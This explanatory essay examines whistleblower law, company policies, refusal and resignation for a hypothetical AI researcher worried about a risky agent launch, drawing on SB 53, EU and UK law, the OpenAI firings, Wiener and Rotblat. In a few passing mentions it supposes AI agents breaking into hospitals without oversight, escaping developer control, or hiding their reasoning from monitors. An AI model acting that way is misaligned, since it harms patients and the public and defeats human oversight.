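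R should go to the press last, and only with a further reason, such as that officials have ignored a well-documented danger or that the people at risk could protect themselves if they knew. In the second case, R may not need the press. R could ask a group that circulates security warnings among hospitals to tell its members that AI agents able to work unsupervised for days will soon be on sale, and that they should check which of their systems outsiders can reach. That warning reveals something about the company's plans, but nothing that would help a competitor copy the method or a criminal misuse it.

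## What the law and employers' rules protect

R would find it easier to take a warning to a regulator if the company could not legally punish R for it. A disclosure is "protected" if the law forbids retaliation for it, and most whistleblower laws protect only reports that somebody has broken the law. An accountant who is dismissed for reporting forged invoices has a strong claim against her employer. R, however, wants to report a launch that is probably legal. Most American employees work "at will", meaning the employer can dismiss them for almost any reason the law does not forbid. In much of the country, R's company could therefore dismiss R for the report and owe R nothing.

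### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees had to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement or risk losing shares that had already vested. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. The dispute over these terms first showed many people how little protection AI researchers had.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had left OpenAI that April. Transformer quotes him as having lost confidence that the company "would behave responsibly" as AI approached human ability. He refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. His position was in one way worse than R's, because he had already earned those shares, whereas R would give up unvested shares.

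OpenAI backed down after the press reported the story. Its chief executive said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and it released former employees from the non-disparagement clause unless the clause bound both sides. The threat to take back shares could silence people even if OpenAI never carried it out, because anyone who signed had to keep quiet about both the agreement and the company.

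In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to give up non-disparagement agreements that cover risk, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to tolerate open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

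That last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because each employee would decide individually whether the other channels had failed. The first request is much easier to defend, since a former employee can call a company reckless without revealing its secrets.

OpenAI and Anthropic have largely met the first request, OpenAI by backing down and Anthropic by promising not to use such agreements to silence safety concerns. But ordinary confidentiality agreements remain. A researcher can now resign and say that a product is dangerous, yet may still break a contract by publishing the test that shows it.

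### Who can report a danger in California

California's SB 53, a frontier AI law in effect since January 2026, partly closes the gap. Its main whistleblowing provision, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), bars frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" for certain reports. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that a catastrophic risk from the company's work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to the public, or that the company has violated the state's rules for frontier developers. The employee does not have to show that the danger itself is illegal.

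R may not be a covered employee. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines the term as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A safety researcher who tests agents for dangerous behaviour almost certainly qualifies, but R's job is to make the agents work for longer.

*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, notes that a broad reading of the law could cover anyone with some responsibility for information security, because theft of a model can be a critical safety incident. A narrow reading could exclude even some of the safety team. R could argue that running the three-day test counts as assessing risk, but would be risking the job on how a court later interprets one sentence.

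The legislature chose the narrower wording. An earlier version of the bill protected "an employee", which would have included R, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. The California Assembly's analysis of a later version lists the removal of contractors from the protections. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. Removing contractors matters because, as LawAI notes, AI companies often hire them to attack a model to find its weaknesses.

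The harm must also be large and of a particular kind. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. The model must do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
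- escape the control of its developer or user.

R's fear of an agent breaking into hospitals on its own fits the second description. If a criminal directs the agent, LawAI thinks the law does not cover the risk, however many people might die. A break-in that killed 49 patients would be too small to count unless the injuries or the damage took it over the threshold. Harm that built up through many separate break-ins might not count either, because the law requires a single incident.

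The law sets no minimum probability of harm. R would need reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific and substantial, and that belief could be reasonable even if the colleague's estimate of 0.5% later proved right. But the 5% estimate is R's own judgement, so R would do better to rely on the test in which 12 of 100 runs went wrong.

SB 53 also protects covered employees only when they report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. This list omits newspapers and external evaluators, so R could lose the law's protection by taking the concern to the outsiders most likely to understand it.

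### A broken rule is easier to report

R has a better route if the company has violated SB 53 itself. California's general whistleblower law protects every employee, covered or not, who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency or a suitable superior. SB 53 requires a large developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It also prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about such risks. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

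If the company's framework sets a limit on risk and the company's own tests show that the product exceeds that limit, R can report a violation of law without proving anything about R's job description. R should therefore compare the test results with the published framework before arguing about who is a covered employee. The comparison will not help if the framework is vague. A low estimate of risk is also not a violation merely because R thinks it wrong, since the Assembly's analysis records an exemption for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

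The law may not apply to every company that readers would call a frontier developer. The threshold is a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and companies do not always publish how many they used. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. More companies presumably meet the threshold now.

### What a Californian report achieves

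Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. They must update the employee on the investigation every month and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except that a director accused in a report does not see it. A quarterly schedule is slow for R, because the product launches in three months and a report filed in the second week might not reach the board until around launch day.

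An employee may use the reporting channel on a good-faith belief, but the rule against retaliation protects only those with reasonable cause. LawAI gives the example of someone who reports honestly but on weak evidence, and whose name then gets out. That person may have no claim if the company retaliates, even though they used the channel properly.

An employee who does qualify has useful legal protections. In court, the employee must first show that the protected report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the company's action. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a stricter standard, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. The court can order temporary relief while the case continues, must consider the effect on other employees' willingness to speak, and can make a losing company pay the employee's legal fees.

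Suppose R sends a one-page warning to the Attorney General and the company dismisses R for "poor judgement". The company would struggle to meet that standard. If R also copied 4,000 internal documents to a personal laptop, the company would have a much better case that it would have dismissed anyone who did that.

The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. A $10,000 penalty will hardly deter a company with $500 million in revenue, so deterrence depends mostly on the threat of a lawsuit.

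SB 53 may keep R employed after R makes a report, but the officials who receive it may be unable to act on it. LawAI observes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, that the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks.

### The European Union

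The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in many fields. Since 2 August 2026 it has also covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The directive protects employees in any role, contractors, shareholders and job applicants, as well as a whistleblower's colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. LawAI contrasts this with California, where a company could retaliate against a whistleblower's spouse who works in the same industry.

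A whistleblower must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns a breach. This covers more than most American law does, for two reasons. First, a "breach" includes conduct that obeys the letter of the rules but defeats their purpose. Second, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so launching a product with a serious known danger could itself be a breach. R could plausibly argue that this duty included six months of affordable safeguards. The company would answer that its own assessment found the risk acceptable, and the courts have had little time to settle such disputes.

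The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises such models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. It lets people report in any official EU language, stay anonymous and answer follow-up questions through an encrypted inbox. For about the first eight months, people reporting breaches of the AI Act through it had to rely mainly on that anonymity, because the directive did not yet protect reports about the Act as such.

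R can go to an authority without reporting internally first. The authority normally has three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases, so R might hear nothing before the launch. The directive also protects people who go public if the authority fails to act in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. A 5% chance of disaster may not count as a "manifest" danger.

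All this is most useful to someone who works in the EU. R can send a report to Brussels from San Francisco, but an American court would apply American employment law to R's dismissal.

### Investors and trade secrets

Companies that raise money from the public or private investors must not deceive them, so R may also be able to report deception to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Under SEC Rule 21F-17, nobody may impede a person from telling the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the SEC that the company's agreements required staff to get permission before speaking to regulators. OpenAI said that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

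Breaking the rule can be expensive. In 2023 the investment firm D. E. Shaw paid $10 million over agreements that the SEC said discouraged employees from reporting to the agency. By comparison, California's maximum penalty for a single act of retaliation is $10,000.

The SEC also pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in successful cases with penalties above $1 million, and federal law forbids employers to retaliate against people who report to it. R would need to believe that the company had misled investors, for example by telling them that tests had found no serious problem. If the company describes catastrophic risks frankly in its share prospectus, R has little to report, although those risks may be just as large.

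Trade-secret law has a similar limit. Since 2016, American employees have been immune from trade-secret liability for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity probably applies if R shows a lawyer the test results to find out whether the launch violates SB 53, but probably not if R already accepts that the launch is legal and shows them to an official as a warning.

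### New York, Illinois and the United Kingdom

Some general employment laws protect R better than the laws written for AI. New York's labour law protects employees, former employees and contractors who tell a supervisor or public body about something they reasonably believe poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The danger need not involve breaking the law, and LawAI notes that significant harm to even one person is enough. R would usually have to make a good-faith effort to tell the employer first, which R has done. The state's RAISE Act, a frontier safety law that takes effect in January 2027, appears to add no whistleblower rule, but the labour law would leave R with little need for one.

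Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the exception to state laws that protect only reports of illegality. Illinois seems to be another exception. Since January 2025, its general Whistleblower Act has protected employees who report in good faith what they believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

British law also gives workers fairly broad protection. A worker can make a protected disclosure if they reasonably believe that it is in the public interest and tends to show that "the health or safety of any individual" has been, is being or is likely to be endangered. The danger need not be illegal, and a contract is void to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so the law protects many frontier researchers.

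The company's lawyers might argue that a disaster is not "likely", since R thinks it has only a 5% chance. In *Kraus v Penna* (2004), a case about an employer's expected failure to meet a legal obligation, a British appeal tribunal read the word to mean more probable than not. The best reply is that the law requires only that someone is likely to be *endangered*, not that they are likely to die. People living beside a dam with a 5% chance of bursting are certainly in danger today. That seems the more natural reading, but R would need a tribunal to agree.

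Britain has no regulator responsible for AI safety in general, so R may not know which official to tell. But British law can protect a disclosure to others, including the press, if the worker has already told the employer much the same thing, believes it to be substantially true, is not acting for personal gain and behaves reasonably. R's one-page account would fit these conditions better than a folder of stolen files.

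### The federal bill

The Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would extend protection like New York's across the United States. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would protect current and former employees and contractors of AI companies who report violations of federal law, security weaknesses that could let someone steal the technology, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger to the public. It would allow six years to bring a claim but offer no financial reward.

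Sayidali and colleagues call it the strongest proposal available, because it covers "substantial and specific" dangers that are not yet illegal. They add that the law for federal employees already uses those words, and that courts have not read them as requiring a catastrophe. They also praise its ban on contracts that force employees to take disputes to private arbitration, out of public view. They say that under present law, someone who had foreseen the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and warned the government could not have been sure of protection.

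Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November. He and Senator Chris Coons had also offered nearly identical language as an amendment to the annual defence bill. If Congress passes neither version before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November and that many voters cared about AI, which may help a bill with sponsors from both parties.

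Another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, could weaken the state rules. It would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal ones, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. If SB 53's duties disappeared, Californian employees could no longer report violations of them. A federal replacement would protect those employees as well as SB 53 does only if it contained an equally good whistleblower clause.

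### Whether R would have protection

The table applies if R works in the place concerned and honestly warns a suitable authority about a launch that R believes is dangerous but cannot show to be illegal.

| Law, as of December 2026 | R as a capability researcher | R as a safety researcher |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Doubtful, unless R's duties include handling safety risks | Probably, if the feared harm counts as catastrophic |
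| California, general law | No, unless R reasonably suspects a violation, including of SB 53 | The same |
| EU directive and AI Act | Possibly, if the danger suggests a breach of the duty to reduce risk | The same |
| US securities law | No, unless investors may have been misled | The same |
| US trade-secret immunity | No, unless R is reporting or investigating a suspected violation | The same |
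| New York | Probably | Probably |
| Illinois | Probably | Probably |
| United Kingdom | Probably, with some doubt about "likely" | The same |
| Federal AI whistleblower bill | Not yet law; would probably protect R | Not yet law; would probably protect R |

R's job matters only under SB 53, which restricts protection to safety staff, perhaps because they are better placed to judge a catastrophic risk. LawAI considers the restriction an advantage because it should lead to better-informed reports. But the person who built a method is often the first to know how it fails. The requirement of reasonable cause already excludes people who don't understand what they are reporting, so the restriction mostly excludes people who do understand it, like R.

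### What the companies promise

A company can protect its staff where the law does not. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. The policy offers an anonymous hotline and promises not to retaliate against people who report in good faith. In summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI was the only leading developer that had published its full whistleblowing policy. Staff at the other companies could presumably read their own employer's policy, but outsiders could not compare the policy with what the company did.

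Google's code of conduct forbids retaliation against a worker who reports a possible violation of the code, company policy or the law. Like Anthropic's anonymous channel and most statutes, it might not cover R's concern, because R's managers may have followed every rule. A better policy would also protect an honest report that the rules allow a serious danger.

Companies differ more on contact with outside evaluators. In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to give staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, "employee-like access" to its offices and systems. It told employees to share information with METR, except in certain categories such as the internal designs of its models. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report syndicated in Hindustan Times, adds that OpenAI placed researchers from METR and another non-profit,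 Redwood Research, inside the company in a pilot. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

A clear instruction to share helps an anxious employee a great deal, because they don't have to guess what counts as a leak. Excluding architectures is understandable, since a rival could copy them, but it means the employee isn't allowed to describe the architecture to the evaluator even if the danger comes from it. R's method would probably fall into some protected category, though the results of the three-day test might not.

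Such policies are also weaker than statutes. A company can rewrite its own policy, and R might struggle to persuade a court that a general promise not to retaliate was part of the employment contract. Before relying on a policy, R should find out whether it covers dangers that break no law and whether it names the people outside the company R may talk to.

### Thirty whistleblowers

People who report wrongdoing often suffer for it even when the law is on their side. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 cases drawn at random from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. Beri and Baker spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each, using interviews and news reports to fill in 58 items about the person,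 the employer and what happened. When they could not establish a fact, they gave a range. For example, if 17 people certainly suffered retaliation and three others may have, the figure is 57–67%.

Of 30 whistleblowers, 27–37% suffered harassment, and employers unjustly dismissed 20–30%. At least four received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43–57%, while 17–30% ended up better off, including Erin Brockovich, who received $2.5 million from a pollution settlement.

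Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside the organisation and half outside it, but at least 83% eventually told outsiders. This fits the common story of a person who tries a manager first and gives up. At least 87% seemed to have some moral motive, and at least a third also had a grudge. Between a fifth and a third had been complicit in the wrongdoing, like R.

Only four people sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it. Beri and Baker think the number is low partly because of how they found their cases, since anonymous whistleblowers rarely become famous. They also suspect that stress led some people to make bad decisions. In an earlier study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers, half reported health problems from stress, such as panic attacks and insomnia.

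R should not read these figures as odds. Every whistleblower in the sample eventually got a report through, and the lists favour well-known cases, nearly three quarters of them American. The sample may overstate how common retaliation is, because retaliation makes a better news story. It may also understate how common it is, because people who were fired before anybody listened would never have reached the lists. Even a perfectly random sample of 30 could miss the true rate by about 18 percentage points either way by chance. None of the cases is recent enough to involve one of today's frontier developers.

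Beri and Baker recommend a dedicated AI whistleblower office with anonymous reporting, legal protection, enough staff, and advice for people who aren't sure whether they have seen a violation. Advice would help R most, since R's main difficulty is knowing which law, if any, the launch violates. Staffing is also a problem. The SEC received almost 25,000 reports in its 2024 financial year and rewarded 47 people.

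They also recommend paying whistleblowers a share of any penalty, as the SEC does. Under SB 53, a 30% share of the maximum $1 million penalty would be $300,000, far less than the $2 million value of R's unvested shares in the earlier invented example. Beri and Baker accept that the penalties would have to be much larger. Rewards also give no incentive to report dangers that are lawful, because there is no penalty to share.

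### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni had also worked on the investigation and was trying to get several companies to agree to keep their models' written reasoning visible to people. Wang had signed the summer's letter on slowing AI development.

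OpenAI's account begins on 1 September, when the news site The Information published leaked claims about the design of the company's new model, Astra, including that it revealed less of its thinking than earlier models. OpenAI opened an investigation. According to the Hindustan Times, its security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had exchanged disappearing messages on the app Signal with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected source of the leak.

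OpenAI said that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information." Its research leaders also claimed a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described in public, in a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns and said that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising them. A spokeswoman said that Signal was not an approved channel but that its use was not the only reason for the firings.

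The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that the company told him verbally it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. He said it gave him no details and put nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job." He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

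Balesni gave a similar account. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company accused him of "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He said he had removed company secrets from his proposal before sharing it with Greenblatt, and that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that he believes the company dismissed them for putting safety above its near-term interests.

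Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She said she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove that access, and that she had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI later said it had no problem with the access itself, so the public has no clear idea what she did wrong.

Later reporting has not settled the dispute. Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denies being the source of any leak to The Information. The Hans India reports in *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* that OpenAI alleged a "pattern of misconduct" but gave no details. thezvi writes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who commented believed the researchers. Those outsiders had not seen the messages, so their opinion mainly shows how little they trust OpenAI.

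Some of the evidence fits both accounts. Three outspoken safety researchers losing their jobs on the same day looks like retaliation, but they were also among the people who talked most to outside experts, so an honest search for a leak would have led to them too. The article in The Information gave OpenAI a reason to investigate that was unrelated to their opinions. Korbak, however, says disappearing messages are a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. If OpenAI tolerated such messages among staff who had not criticised it, that would support his suspicion, but nobody outside the company has published the comparison.

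No one has proven that any of the three disclosed a secret or that their safety work led to the dismissals, but both could be true. SB 53 allows for mixed motives, requiring the company to justify itself if a protected report was even a contributing factor. All three worked on safety and probably count as covered employees, and their warnings to senior staff could be protected if they concerned a catastrophic risk. Their conversations with METR and Greenblatt are a weaker basis for a claim, because the law does not list evaluators among the people an employee may tell.

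OpenAI has had similar disputes before. In April 2024 it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Sayidali and colleagues report that in January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Although three disputes do not prove a policy of retaliation, they show how hard it is for an outsider or a court to discover an employer's motive when the person who raised a concern is also accused of breaking a rule.

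The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to withdraw from outside oversight. It has not openly withdrawn, and the pilot with METR and Redwood suggests that it isn't doing so. They also feared that staff would say less to the evaluators who do come in, which is harder to check. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for conversations with auditors. Both sides should want this, since OpenAI could then cite the rule that somebody broke.

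Until R's company has such rules, R should ask for written permission before discussing the three-day test with anyone outside the company. The permission should name the evaluator, the subject and the channel. R should also keep the messages. Disappearing messages can protect a secret from a hacker, but they leave R without proof of having followed the terms of the permission.

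## Refusing the work and resigning

Suppose R has objected and lost, and the regulator has not answered R's one-page report. The company now wants R to start preparing the method for release. R can refuse that task and keep the job, or leave the company.

### Conscientious refusal

Medicine and military service have the best-developed rules on conscientious refusal. Britain's Abortion Act 1967 lets doctors and nurses decline to take part in abortions, except when a woman needs one to save her life or prevent grave permanent injury. American draft law excuses people who object to "participation in war in any form" and usually requires them to do non-combat or civilian work instead.

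R objects only to the launch date and would gladly do the same work for a launch in month nine. American law gives little help to selective objectors. In *Gillette v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to exempt men who objected only to the Vietnam War, partly because it doubted that officials could judge such claims fairly. R's managers may likewise doubt that they can fairly judge an objection to one launch date.

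R's refusal is more like that of an anaesthetist who won't put a patient under until a test result arrives. Nobody treats the anaesthetist's refusal as a plea for special treatment, and the hospital can end it by getting the result. R's managers can likewise end R's refusal by agreeing to the safeguards.

The managers still have to decide whether R means it. Draft boards looked for signs that a man had held his belief before it became useful to him, and R's dated memorandum is good evidence that R did. R will be less convincing if the refusal gets R out of dull work and back to inventing things, so R should offer to spend the same hours on safeguards or on some other job that nobody wants. Refusing proves less about R's sincerity than resigning would, because R's shares will still vest in month four unless the company dismisses R.

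R also has to decide how much to refuse. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court held that the legal right to refuse to take part in abortions on grounds of conscience covers hands-on participation but not supervising the staff who carry out the treatment. By that standard, R could refuse to adapt the method for customers, but not to maintain a general tool that the product team uses. A wider refusal might be sincere, but the company would find it much harder to accommodate.

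If R refuses, somebody else must do the work. In Italy, for example, more than half of gynaecologists refuse to perform abortions, which leaves a minority to perform them all. If R's task takes 400 hours, four colleagues might each have to find an extra 100. R can take over some of their other tasks, but one of them may share R's doubts and feel less able to refuse. R should tell colleagues early, so that they can make their own decisions before the managers reassign the task.

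Handing over the work is the most awkward part of refusing it. British doctors who refuse a treatment must still make sure the patient can find another doctor. If R is as helpful in training a successor, the launch may go ahead on time. But a patient has a claim to treatment, and R's company has no comparable claim to R's help with a launch that R thinks dangerous. R may therefore decline to teach the successor how to ship the product. R should still hand over existing notes, which belong to the company, and explain everything R knows about how the agents fail.

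A company has selfish reasons to accept all this. An engineer who distrusts a project may do it badly, and a quiet reassignment harms the company less than a public resignation. Managers also learn something that the safety report may not contain if three of the five people who understand a method won't help release it. In 2018 a group of Google engineers refused to build a security feature that would have helped the company win sensitive military contracts, and Google reportedly postponed it. The company will fear that one exception will lead to many. It could limit them by ruling out refusals in emergencies, such as when a product already on sale needs an urgent repair.

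### Wiener and the missile paper

The mathematician Norbert Wiener refused a much smaller request. A researcher at an aircraft company had asked him for a copy of a paper related to guided missiles, which Wiener had written for the American government during the war. Wiener (1947) answered in *A Scientist Rebels*, an open letter in the *Atlantic Monthly*, that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, providing scientific information was "not a necessarily innocent act". He thought scientists who worked on weapons ended up giving unlimited power to the people they least trusted to use it.

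Wiener knew that despite his refusal, the company could get a copy of the paper from the government organisation that owned it, so he could "only protest pro forma". But the paper was out of print, and he was glad that this gave him a chance to raise the issue. He sent the letter to other scientists so that they could decide for themselves before they received similar requests. According to Strand's *The ‘Rebellious Scientist’ Who Inspired Kurt Vonnegut*, in January 1947 he also cancelled a talk at a computing conference because the military had funded it.

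Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, a sympathetic article in the socialist newspaper *Labor Action*, called Wiener's refusal honourable but of limited use. That is fair about the old paper, which could be found in an archive. But Wiener also said that he did not expect to publish future work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists", and if he did not write such papers, nobody could get them from an archive.

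R's refusal would be less symbolic than Wiener's, since the company can't get R's know-how from an archive before month three. R would also have more to lose, because Wiener was a famous professor who did not work for the aircraft company. Wiener was also partly wrong about missiles. He said they could only kill foreign civilians and would protect nobody at home, but later missiles have shot down bombers and incoming rockets. Someone who refuses sincerely can still misjudge the technology, so R should keep listening to the colleague whose estimate is 0.5% after refusing.

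### What a resignation can achieve

Resigning ends R's future contribution and deprives the company of R's skill, but the company keeps the method. Resigning silently does little else, because the managers may suppose that R had a better offer, and the public hears nothing.

If R resigns and explains why, R adds the testimony of someone who has seen the system. If R then campaigns, R can also answer questions, brief politicians and correct the company's account, but has less time for technical work.

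R's replacement numbers show how much the explanation might matter. At an 80% chance of replacement, R's departure raises the risk from 5% to 5.4%. If *t* is the chance that a public explanation wins the six-month delay, which is worth three percentage points, leaving makes the public safer when

*t* × 3 > 0.4,

that is, when the chance is above about 13%. On these figures a silent resignation does slight harm, whereas a well-publicised one might do some good. But 13% may be optimistic for one engineer whom few people have heard of.

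### Rotblat leaves the bomb project

Joseph Rotblat worked on the atomic bomb because he feared that Germany would build one first. He wanted it only as a deterrent. "My scenario never envisaged that we should use it, not even against the Germans," he wrote in *Leaving the bomb project* (1985, quoted in Miller 2005).

*Rotblat Account*, a long extract from that article, explains how this reason for staying disappeared. In March 1944 General Groves said over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies. The physicist Niels Bohr told Rotblat that he expected an arms race between East and West. When it became clear late in 1944 that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, Rotblat asked to go home to Britain.

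The security service had a thick file of allegations that Rotblat was planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He could show that much of it was invented, because it included dates of conversations that he could check. The intelligence chief conceded that the file was worthless but insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. He sailed on Christmas Eve 1944.

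*Retrospective*, Holdren's obituary of Rotblat in *Science*, calls him the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds. Rotblat wondered why others who had joined out of fear of Germany did not leave too. The reason he heard most often was scientific curiosity about whether the calculations were right, and these scientists thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. A third group agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers.

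Rotblat thought all these people were a minority, and that most of the scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it. This is one man's impression, written forty years later, and he had been forbidden to discuss the matter with colleagues once he announced he was leaving. But the reasons sound plausible, and R probably works with people who would give similar ones. Curiosity is the most dangerous of these reasons for R, because by the time the method is known to work in a product, the company will no longer need R.

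Rotblat's departure did not stop the bomb, which the Americans tested less than seven months later. Because he had to hide his reason for leaving, his example could not encourage others to leave. Resigning did free him to do other work. He spent the rest of his academic career on medical physics, helped organise a travelling exhibition on atomic energy called the Atom Train, and worked with Bertrand Russell, which led to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists discussed the nuclear danger. Much of his influence came from what he did in the decades after resigning. He was modest about his courage, and wrote that he could not guarantee he would act differently in a similar war.

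### Seven departures from AI companies

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, left Google in 2023 after working there part-time for a decade. He said he wanted to discuss the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google" and that the company had "acted very responsibly", according to WHDH, a Boston television station. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reports that he denied leaving to criticise Google. The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs* quotes him as saying that he could not speak freely about safety while Google paid him. He has warned about AI ever since, and his Nobel Prize in 2024 brought him a larger audience.

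Hinton was 75 and already famous, so he could give up a part-time job and be sure people would listen. Most researchers can't leave a job as easily or count on being heard if they do.

Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 because he disagreed with its priorities. He was head of alignment and co-led the "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports his complaint that safety had lost out to products. He stayed in the industry, and within weeks he had joined Anthropic, a rival he presumably trusted more, to do similar research.

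Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's safeguards research until February 2026. His farewell letter warned that "the world is in peril" and said he had often seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that he did not specify why he was leaving. He planned to become "invisible" and study poetry, according to Tech Brew (2026), a technology newsletter. The same week, Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned over the introduction of advertising in ChatGPT. She feared the company would break its promises about advertisements because it needed revenue. Because she objected to a specific decision, readers could assess her argument in a way they couldn't assess Sharma's.

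Jacob Coxon's case is the closest to R's, because he did capability research. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". According to the Polish broadcaster RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*, he had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety but concluded that it was racing too.

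The fullest version of Coxon's argument is in a Croatian translation, Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*. He argued that a private company shouldn't take such a risky gamble on everyone's behalf, and that anyone who tries to solve alignment in a hurry should first be extraordinarily sure there is no better way. He was optimistic that American companies could agree on a pace, but thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

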